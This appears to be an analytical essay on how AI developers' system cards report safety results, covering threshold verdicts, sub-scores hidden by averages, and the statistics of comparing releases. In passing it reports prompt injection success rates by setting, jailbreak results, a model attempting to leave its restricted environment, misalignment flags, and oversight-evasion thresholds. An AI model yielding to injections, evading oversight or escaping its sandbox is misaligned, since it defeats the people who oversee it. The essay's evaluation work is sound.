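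The heading is almost certainly right. The same footnote is in the Gemini 3 Pro card, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the correct baseline, so Google probably copied it without changing the name. Another footnote in the February card still refers to the card for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The Gemini 3.6 Flash footnote names the right model, but in the next two cards the footnote names Gemini 3 Flash while the headings name Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

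The table gives only the change in score, so readers can't check which model's score Google subtracted. If it included both models' scores, a wrong footnote would do little harm, because readers could do the subtraction themselves.

### Why a change needs a level

Suppose a new model breaks policy on 0.33 percentage points more of the test prompts than the old one did. Google's table would show this change as +0.33%, whatever the old rate was. If the old rate was 0.5%, the new rate is 0.83%, and violations have risen by 66%. If it was 20%, the new rate is 20.33%, and violations have risen by less than 2%.

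The change in points shows that, in both cases, the new model gives 33 more bad answers for every 10,000 test prompts. But most readers would react differently to the two results. In the first case, failures were rare and are now much more frequent, so readers might ask what changed in training. In the second, the model was already failing on a fifth of the prompts, which is a bigger worry than the increase.

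Readers can sometimes work out a minimum violation rate from a reported increase, because the earlier rate can't have been below zero. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the image test was 3.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it must have been at least 3.1%. If Google used the same image test in February, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.33-point improvement removed at most about a tenth of the violations. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have broken policy on at least 5.4% of the multilingual test. These figures assume that Google's scores are simple shares of flagged answers, including any false positives, and the true rates could be much higher.

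Adding up the changes from several cards is less reliable. Multilingual safety improved by 5.45 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.48 in Gemini 3.7 Flash, then worsened by 5.4 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Added together, these changes make Gemini 3.8 Flash about half a point better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the starting point. But in every card Google warns that it has improved its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. If the tests became stricter or easier between cards, the sum could be wrong by more than half a point. If Google published levels, readers could at least see whether the same model's score had changed from one card to the next, as they can with OpenAI's cards.

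Google does publish levels for other results. The table of general abilities in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the card, has scores for both Gemini models and several competitors. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the score rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images and text together, it fell from 81.0% to 80.5%. Readers can see that the second result is a small drop from a fairly high score, but they can't judge changes this way from the safety table in the same document.

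A pass and a trend together don't show how close a model is to failing. If a model passed its launch threshold and its violation rate rose by 0.10 points, the reader knows that Google still considers the rate acceptable, but not how many more increases of that size would make the model fail.

### Verdicts that rest on judgement

Other developers also find it hard to draw these lines. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes setting and evaluating the thresholds as challenging.

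OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the result of each biology test with an "indicative threshold" and counts how many thresholds the model exceeds. For the High level, which concerns helping novices create known biological threats, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna each exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treats both models as High.

OpenAI gives the reader much more than the count. It set most of the four thresholds by testing experts. For a set of questions about faulty lab protocols, for example, the threshold was 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This was the only test on which both models fell short, and Sol scored 44.14%. On a test of practical lab knowledge, the threshold was 80%, and the better model scored 82.97%. That score counts refusals as correct, and a different rule might have changed the count.

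For the Critical level, which covers novel threats and work that needs no human help, OpenAI reports that the models exceeded 0 out of 2 thresholds, but its table lists three tests. In the first, the model must pick out the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target, with a threshold of 30%. In the second, it designs DNA sequences and must beat a freely available program 90% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold on both. It skipped the third test, which involves predicting how well variants of a viral shell will package, because two results below the threshold out of three were enough to decide the outcome under its majority rule.

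OpenAI is right that the third test couldn't have changed the verdict, but readers could still have learned from it how the model was developing. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 on that test against a threshold of 0.600, which is closer than "0 out of 2" might suggest. We don't know whether the August version came closer. Under the majority rule, a model could also do extremely well on one of the three tests and remain below Critical.

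The Critical thresholds come from a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. Because biological projects have many steps and errors compound, OpenAI expects a real shift in capability only when a model succeeds fairly often at each step. This is a plausible argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 30% rather than 25% or 40%.

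OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity, even though the model was below the High threshold on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. In the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI had described excellent results on all its cyber tests as necessary for the High level. OpenAI's judgement made the verdict on Luna more cautious, because a High model gets stronger safeguards.

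Anthropic reaches weapons verdicts for its less capable models mainly by comparing them with its other models. It treats Claude Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. For CB-2, which covers novel weapons, Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are far more capable than Haiku. None of those models has reached CB-2, so Anthropic concludes that Haiku hasn't either.

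This saves testing and is reasonable if the ranking is right. But the verdict on Haiku is no more reliable than the verdicts on the stronger models, and the ranking is an estimate. Haiku did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

Anthropic's two summaries also don't quite agree about Sonnet 5.5. In one, its abilities are similar to or below those of Claude Opus 5. In the other, Haiku is "below" Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet is stronger than Opus. With scores, readers could see which summary is right.

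Two models with the same status can also differ enough for the developer to give them different safeguards. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have both reached CB-1 but not CB-2, yet Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate biology research. A customer who compared only the two verdicts would not expect this difference.

### When the line moves

A verdict can change because the model changed or because the developer redrew the threshold. Google's CBRN results include an example of a redrawn threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its framework with "sharpened" CCL definitions. Two months later, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold.

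Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and showed no significant change on a virology test, so it was not obviously less capable. Google DeepMind explains that the new framework is a more direct measure of the extra harm a model could cause in the real world, while the old one focused on capability in isolation. That may be a better standard, since a model can know a lot of biology and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. But a reader comparing the two statuses would see a lower risk when Google had mainly changed how it measured risk.

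The current framework allows further changes of this kind. When a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that its risks are acceptable and that it is still far from the CCL, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". This can be reasonable because a threshold set too low would leave Google with a permanent alert and no useful information. But if Google doesn't publish the old and new thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the threshold for a good reason or for convenience.

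Google also moved a threshold from one tier to another. In April 2026, it added tracked capability levels for risks of significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, praised the new tier because it triggers risk management before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). This is true for CBRN risks, where Google added a tracked level and kept the CCL.

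The effect was different for misalignment, where a former CCL became a tracked level with almost the same wording. The CCL had covered models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out their undermining human control. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before it releases a model that has reached a CCL, but only a risk assessment for a tracked level.

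The models were improving in this area. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model could solve consistently, but its results on others were uneven, and Google put it below the alert threshold. By August, Google judged Gemini 3.7 Flash to be even better at situational awareness, though unable to get around the restrictions of its test environment. Google's verdict was "CCLs not reached" in February and "TCL not reached" in August. Despite the similar wording, reaching a CCL would have had different consequences from reaching a TCL.

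The CBRN row for Gemini 3.7 Flash shows how much a written explanation can add to a verdict. Some of Google's experts got accurate and usable information from the model at every stage of both weapons scenarios they tested, so Google judged that it had reached the alert threshold. Google still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when experts steered it. Because Google gave its reasons, a reader can evaluate the decision and may disagree with it.

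Google left most of this out of the Gemini 3.8 Flash card a month later. It did not repeat the full assessment because it found no meaningful new capabilities. In the new card, Google states that Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach any tracked or critical level and that the new model is unlikely to either. It doesn't mention that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CBRN and cyber alert thresholds, so readers have to open the older card to learn this.

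### What a pass commits the developer to

A pass is a public statement that can turn out to be false. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches no tracked or critical capability level counts as an acceptable risk for release, while one that reaches the critical capability level for cyber needs a safety case first. If someone later showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had been above that level in February, it would mean Google had released the model without the safety case its own rules require. A vaguer statement, such as that Google takes cyber risk seriously, couldn't be disproved in this way.

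Outsiders hold developers to such statements. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) contrasted the omission with the company's earlier promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed to Google's 2023 commitments to the Biden administration and to a code of conduct for AI developers adopted by the G7 countries. Such a promise is easy to check because readers only need to see whether a card exists.

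A capability verdict is harder to check. Evidence that criminals had used Gemini 3.1 Pro in a serious attack would count against "CCL not reached", but Google could reply that the model's help was not "sufficient" or the harm not "severe". OpenAI would find it harder to make this kind of reply about its test of lab protocols, because the 54% threshold is public and OpenAI adapted the 108 questions from a published dataset. Other researchers could build a similar test and compare the model's score with the threshold. They can't do that with Google's child safety threshold, because the cards don't state it.

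## What do sub-scores show that a category result hides?

If Google published its child safety threshold and each model's score, outsiders could check whether a model had passed. They still couldn't tell whether it had become worse at handling one kind of harm, because a category result averages several tests, and gains on some can cancel out a loss on another.

### A category that improves while one part gets worse

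Suppose a developer tests a model's handling of self-harm using three sets of 400 prompts: single messages, messages with an image, and long conversations. The model passes if its safe response rate for the whole category is at least 0.94. The scores in this table are invented.

| Sub-test | Old model | New model | Unsafe answers, old | Unsafe answers, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0.94 | 0.99 | 24 | 4 |
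| Images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 | 4 |
| Long conversations | 0.96 | 0.90 | 16 | 40 |
| Whole category | 0.95 | 0.96 | 60 | 48 |

The developer could truthfully report that the new model passed and that its score went up. But in long conversations, which had been the old model's best test, the number of unsafe answers rose from 16 to 40. That sub-score is now the new model's worst and is below the pass mark for the category.

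The new model gave 12 fewer unsafe answers in total, so it is the safer model if all the answers are equally harmful and people use it in all three ways equally often. A company whose users mostly have long conversations should prefer the old model, but it couldn't learn this from the category result.

A category result of this kind is a weighted mean of the sub-scores:

*C* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

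Each *s* is a sub-score with weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. When a developer pools all the prompts, each sub-test's weight is its share of the prompts, which is one third in the example. If the weights stay the same, the change in the category score is the weighted mean of the changes in the sub-scores: (0.05 + 0.04 − 0.06) / 3 = 0.01.

When sub-tests are equally weighted, each one affects the category result less as their number grows. With 16 sub-tests, one score would have to fall by 0.16 to lower the category result by 0.01. Because no sub-score can be above 1, the lowest possible sub-score is 1 − *k*(1 − *C*), where *k* is the number of sub-tests and *C* is the category result. If the category result is 0.96, a sub-score could be as low as 0.88 with three sub-tests, or 0.36 with 16.

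### When the mix of prompts changes

A category result can also change because the sub-scores are weighted differently. Suppose the developer leaves the new model unchanged but changes the test to 550 single messages, 550 image prompts and 100 long conversations. The sub-scores are still 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90, but the category result rises from 0.96 to about 0.98.

If the mix changes enough, the category can move in the opposite direction to every one of its sub-scores. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Here is a second invented example:

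| Prompts | Old model: safe answers | New model: safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 495 of 500 (0.99) | 882 of 900 (0.98) |
| Hard | 425 of 500 (0.85) | 80 of 100 (0.80) |
| All | 920 of 1,000 (0.92) | 962 of 1,000 (0.96) |

The new model did worse than the old one on both easy and hard prompts. Its overall score was still four points higher because 90% of its prompts were easy, compared with half of the old model's.

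Developers can prevent this by running both models on the same prompts, as they usually do for comparisons within one card. The risk is greater when readers compare scores from different cards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers in a July 2026 prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

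Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between. It had also switched on filters that pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% in the September card, which means attackers succeeded almost four fifths less often than they did against Opus 5 on the same test. Comparing that score with the July figure for Opus 5 would make the drop look like only half.

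Developers also change their categories. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three such changes. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child safety tests into one.

The mix of prompts behind a category score can change unintentionally. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper about a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a test with six safety prompts, graded by a Claude model. The grader refused to score two of the prompts, whatever the answer, so the category average was based on only four, which the original results didn't mention. The same two prompts were left out for every model, so the comparison between models was still fair. If a grader refused to score only the most harmful answers, the least safe models' averages would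 be inflated the most.

A single score can combine results from different models. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every success counted against Fable 5.1 was against Opus 4.8.

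The combined figure is still the right one for customers, who get the same combination of models. The zero doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter determined which requests the model answered.

### Prompt injection by setting

Anthropic reported an overall success rate of 7.1% for prompt injection against Claude Haiku 5.5, but the rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen.

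If 7.1% is a weighted mean of the other three figures, screen tasks had between about 15% and 29% of the weight but accounted for at least half of the attackers' success. The overall rate for Haiku 4.5 was 83.2%, so someone who saw only the drop to 7.1% might think that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem, even though attackers still succeed about one time in four on screen tasks.

Screen tasks were a weakness in earlier models too. VentureBeat compared settings in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

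The setting also affects whether models refuse harmful requests from their own users. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic's pilot tests with screen control turned up kinds of misuse absent or much rarer in text-only chats. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that accept images as well as text. Every model in the study refused less often when it had tools, on all three sets of harmful requests. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of failing to refuse, 13.6%, but its rate rose to 18.1% with them. A refusal score from ordinary chat may therefore be too optimistic for a company building an agent.

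Even a single setting can contain large differences. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attacks in each, and 2.64% of the attacks succeeded when it turned the safeguards off. All 29 successes were in just ten environments. In those ten, the attacker succeeded 29% of the time, and in the other hundred, never. (With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded anywhere.)

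### What fell in Claude Mythos 5.1

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran the safety tests below without most of those safeguards, and summarizes the results as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. The table shows the share of acceptable responses, so higher is better. The first three columns are for the bare model, and the last is for claude.ai, where Anthropic's standing instructions apply.

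| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all 16 policy areas | 94.67% | 97.09% | 96.34% | 99.53% |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 97.88% | 96.89% | 99.43% |
| Self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 99.67% | 99.28% | 100% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 60% | 54% | 69% | 94% |
| Child safety, single requests | 99.90% | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
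| Child safety, long conversations | 84% | 89% | 86% | 100% |
| Elections, long conversations | 90% | 93% | 91% | 88% |

In the first row, the share of unsafe answers from the bare model rose from 2.91% to 5.33%. Anthropic attributes most of the gap with Opus 5 to illegal substances, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence. It doesn't give a score for illegal substances, but we can make a rough estimate. If all 16 policy areas have equal weight and illegal substances account for more than half of the 1.67-point gap, the score in that area must be at least 13 points below Opus 5's.

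The drop may be less serious than it sounds. Anthropic says the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail, such as declining to name a dose but explaining how to make an injection safer. Its grading is deliberately strict, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use. Anthropic had already noted part of the problem in July, when it described Opus 5 as performing "comparably" to Opus 4.8 but giving longer and more detailed answers than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

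Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as performing "comparably" to Mythos 5 on disordered eating, but the sub-scores give readers good reason to question that summary. The share of unsafe answers roughly doubled, from 2.12% to 4.31%, and Anthropic's published error margins for the two scores don't overlap.

In long conversations, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. The changes on self-harm, child safety and elections are within the error margins, which reach 14 points for self-harm.

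In the tests of agents, Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious coding requests than Opus 5 did (90.3% versus 83.6%) but fewer of the harmful tasks that involved operating a computer (85.7% versus 93.8%). If Anthropic had reported only the average of the two, readers would have seen almost no change, from 88.7% for Opus 5 to 88.0% for Mythos 5.1.

Disordered eating remained a weak area in the next large model. Later in September, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 95.64% for the bare Claude Opus 5.5, against 96.89% for Opus 5. The score fell only slightly, but the rate of unsafe answers rose by 40%. On claude.ai, the difference between the two models was within the margin of error.

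Anthropic's experts also read long conversations about eating and found improvements that the score doesn't capture. Opus 5.5 had a warmer tone and was less likely to volunteer figures such as an estimated body mass index, which a user might treat as a target. But it was more likely to judge a user's body from a photo, and in one case it commented on whether someone's waist was slim enough for modelling.

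### Severity, language and over-refusal

Two models with similar safe response rates can differ in how harmful their unsafe answers are. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety tests, therefore separately measures violations that someone could readily act on. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers 2.6 times as often as Qwen3.5 (28.43% against 11.06%), but its rate of highly actionable violations was 4.4 times as high (18.55% against 4.24%).

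Failures can also become less severe without becoming less frequent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. For GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, the change in the rate could have been chance, but the violations became clearly less severe. Anthropic reports both the rate and the severity in a test of whether Opus 5.5 tries to leave its restricted computer environment. The model tried in 1.5% of cases, and Anthropic rated all of them as low severity.

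The overall rate for Mythos 5.1 also combines seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If each language has an equal share of the prompts, a seven-point drop in the Hindi score would lower the overall rate by only one point. Google does give multilingual safety its own row, but readers can't tell which languages got worse in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Long conversations affect some harms more than others. In the clearest example from the table above, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.30% of single self-harm requests acceptably but only 60% of long conversations on the subject. The second test is stricter, because one bad answer fails the whole conversation. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) examined harmful requests accompanied by very long texts. Grok 4 Fast's refusals changed very differently from one type of harm to another, while DeepSeek-V3.1's were fairly stable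 across categories.

A safe response rate can also rise because a model refuses more. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate requests and gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of the harmful ones. On claude.ai, unsafe answers fell to 0.47% and refusals of legitimate requests rose to 0.34%. Most people would accept that trade, but they need both numbers to judge it. A model can also improve on both measures at once, as Fable 5.1 did on claude.ai, where it gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer legitimate requests than Opus 5.

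In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) asked people to rate answers from two generations of models for harm on a five-point scale. A refusal and a helpful, harmless answer both get the lowest rating, so the average doesn't show whether a model is cautious or answers well. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than the older ones, which may explain part of any change in their harm scores.

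Honesty tests involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score hardly changed.

### Earlier and outside evidence

Researchers knew about this problem before system cards existed. In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photo. IBM's system was wrong for 12.1% of people overall, but for 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues drew on this research for the face-analysis example in their proposal for model cards.

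In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued that aggregate scores make it hard to know how a system will behave in a particular situation. They asked researchers to break results down by the features that matter and to publish the result for every test item. Other people can then create breakdowns that the developer left out.

Recent studies of language models have found equally large gaps. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covered ten types of risk. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. If the ten types have equal weight, it averaged almost 91% on the other nine. The top six models all gave unsafe answers to at least half of the privacy and impersonation prompts, so choosing a model by its average wouldn't have avoided the problem. In *SafeLawBench*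 (2025), which bases its questions on legal standards, the average safety rate was 68.8%, but rates for individual risk categories ranged from 26.3% to 87.3%.

Those two studies compare categories at one point in time. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares successive versions of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Gemma 4 than against Gemma 2 (12.3% vs. 19.0%), but misinformation attacks succeeded more often (52.8% vs. 16.7%). This is weak evidence that resistance to misinformation attacks really declined, because there were only three runs per model, the misinformation results varied widely between runs, and the two AI graders often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

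### Who needs which sub-score

A children's service would look first at child safety in long conversations. In the September card, Fable 5.1 scores 100% on this test on claude.ai, which is only for adults. The service would have to build its own product on the bare model, which scores 84%, and Anthropic requires customers who serve minors to add their own safeguards. A single child safety score that combined both settings, or combined long conversations with single requests, would mislead this customer.

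A clinic would care more about self-harm, disordered eating and the languages its patients speak. It would also want to know how much the standing instructions matter, since they raise the self-harm score in long conversations from 60% to 94%. General trends are less useful to it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models generally committed fewer violations when controlling a robot that assists patients. The improvement was steady for Claude and GPT models but weaker or uneven for families such as Gemini and Qwen, so a clinic that uses one of those can't assume the next version will be safer.

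A coding firm could mostly ignore these results. It would want to know how often prompt injection succeeds in coding and whether the model helps with legitimate security work. Mythos 5.1 assisted with 98.4% of requests for such work and Opus 5 with 99.7%. If the firm later let its agent operate a computer through the screen, it would need the prompt injection rate for that setting instead.

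## When is a difference between two releases more than noise?

Sub-scores are based on fewer prompts than category results, so chance affects them more. If a developer tested the same model twice with different prompts, the two scores would rarely match exactly. A new release can therefore score lower than the old one without being less safe.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complained that AI developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance. He works at Anthropic and adapted standard statistical methods to tests of language models. Later papers have extended his advice and disputed part of it.

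### Sources of variation

Miller treats the prompts in a test as a random sample of all the prompts the developer could have used. We use a model's answers to 400 self-harm prompts to estimate how it would answer others, and a different 400 might have been slightly easier or harder.

The answers also vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a prompt safely on one run and unsafely on the next. Turning off the randomness doesn't completely remove the variation, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer depending on the hardware or on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*).

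In Miller's framework, the variance of an average score is

(*V* + *R*/*K*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of answers per prompt, *V* is the variation between prompts, and *R* is the average variation between answers to the same prompt. Repeating each prompt reduces only the *R* part. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. After that, the developer needs more prompts.

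In the coding test in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of 61 prohibited requests, each run ten times. If all 610 answers were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about 1.5 percentage points. If the model nearly always gave the same answer to the same request, it would be about 4.7 points, because there would effectively be only 61 observations. Either way, the gap between Haiku's result and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 85.2% is too small to show which model refuses more.

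Related prompts cause a similar problem. In a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, Miller found that treating the translations as independent gave a standard error about half the correct size. In a reading test with many questions per passage, treating the questions as independent gave one a third of the correct size. The standard error can also be too small when a developer translates its safety prompts, or when OpenAI counts every message in a long mental-health conversation, since one bad message makes another more likely.

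Miller's formulas take the grades as given, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. The developer would report an unsafe rate of 5.5%. If the next model is just as safe but writes longer answers, and the grader wrongly flags 4% of the safe ones, the reported rate rises to 7.4%. Adding prompts would only make the false regression look more certain. The developer would need people to regrade a sample of answers from both models.

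Style affects graders' scores. OpenAI says longer answers can earn more points on HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, so it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters. OpenAI also expects its jailbreak results to vary more when attackers get many attempts, because both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack.

Standard errors don't account for mistakes in running a test. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original tests.

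### How large a difference has to be

For two models tested on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the safe response rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *z*. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if the models were equally safe.

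Here is the result for a fall from 0.96 to 0.90, as in the invented example of long self-harm conversations:

| Prompts per model | Unsafe answers, old | Unsafe answers, new | Standard error | *z* | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 40 | 0.018 | 3.35 | 0.025 to 0.095 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.051 | 1.18 | −0.04 to 0.16 |

The fall is significant with 400 prompts but not with 50. The interval in the last column is the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. With 50 prompts, the new model could be anywhere from 16 points worse than the old one to 4 points better.

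The formula is least reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests in which they knew the model's true score. With 100 prompts, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They accept Miller's method for tests with thousands of prompts but advise against it below a few hundred. They also warn that a test's large size doesn't justify using the method on its parts, since each part may have only a few dozen prompts.

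The formula fails when a model gets a perfect score, because the standard error is then zero. In the August card, three earlier models score 1.000 on hate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. For a perfect score on 57 prompts, the smallest number that fits the published scores, this interval runs from about 0.94 to 1. If the test is that size, a later score of 0.965 isn't good evidence of a decline.

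Even a large test can be imprecise if failures are rare. OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 internal coding tasks and found 42 serious flags for misaligned behaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 36% fewer, but the comparison is based on only 108 flags. If no task was flagged for both models, the difference has a *z*-score of about 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

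### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no worse"

A test can miss a real regression because it is too small. The chance that a test detects a regression of a given size is called its power, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose a model's true safe response rate falls from 0.96 to 0.94, so that it gives half as many unsafe answers again. The number of prompts per model needed to detect this with 80% power is

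*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

With 400 prompts per model, the power is only about 25%, so the developer would find no statistically significant difference about three times out of four, even though the model had got worse. Miller did a similar calculation for a three-point difference between two models and suggested that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

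Some of OpenAI's tests seem to be far smaller. In its August card, OpenAI counts GPT-5.6 Sol's extremism score as comparable to its predecessor's, although the score fell from 0.943 to 0.906. If the test has 53 prompts, as the scores suggest, the model gave five unsafe answers instead of three, which could easily be chance. But if OpenAI treated the two results as separate samples, the difference would become significant only at ten unsafe answers, so a model that gave nine, three times as many as its predecessor, could still count as "comparable".

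A developer that wants to claim a new model is no worse should use a non-inferiority test. Drug companies use these to show that a new treatment isn't much less effective than an existing one. The developer states a margin, which is the largest fall it would accept, and must then show that the true fall is probably smaller. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes a result of "no difference" more likely.

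Suppose the margin is two points and both models score 0.96 on separate sets of 400 prompts. The new model would fail, because at the usual 95% confidence level the developer could rule out only drops of more than about 2.3 points. If the models really were equally safe, the developer would need about 1,190 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing.

The acceptable margin may differ by category. A fall from 0.96 to 0.94 means 50% more unsafe answers, which might be tolerable for gore but not for child safety. Small losses can also add up. If five releases in a row each lose 1.5 points, each is within a two-point margin of the one before, but the last is 7.5 points worse than the model before the series. The developer can catch this by also comparing each release with a fixed older model.

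Ordinary significance tests allow the same drift. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol's extremism score comparable to its predecessor's. A month later, it reported that GPT-6 Sol had regressed on extremism compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and again described the difference as not significant. We can't add the two falls together because OpenAI changes its tests between cards, but comparing GPT-6 Sol directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor would be more informative than two separate findings of no significance.

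### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Developers can measure the difference between two models much more precisely, without adding prompts, by giving both models the same ones. Some prompts are hard for every model, and comparing the two models' answers to each prompt removes that source of variation.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which counts only flips, the prompts on which one model's answer was acceptable and the other's wasn't. If the models are equally good, flips should go in each direction about equally often.

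The fall from 0.96 to 0.94 on 400 prompts means 24 unsafe answers instead of 16. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, *z* is 1.3, and chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 10% of the time. But if both models failed on 12 of the same prompts, the old model failed alone on 4 and the new model failed alone on 12, so 12 of the 16 changed results were for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more of 16 would be for the worse only 3.8% of the time, so the regression is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the models had no failures in common, 24 of 40 changes would be for the worse, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 13% of the time.

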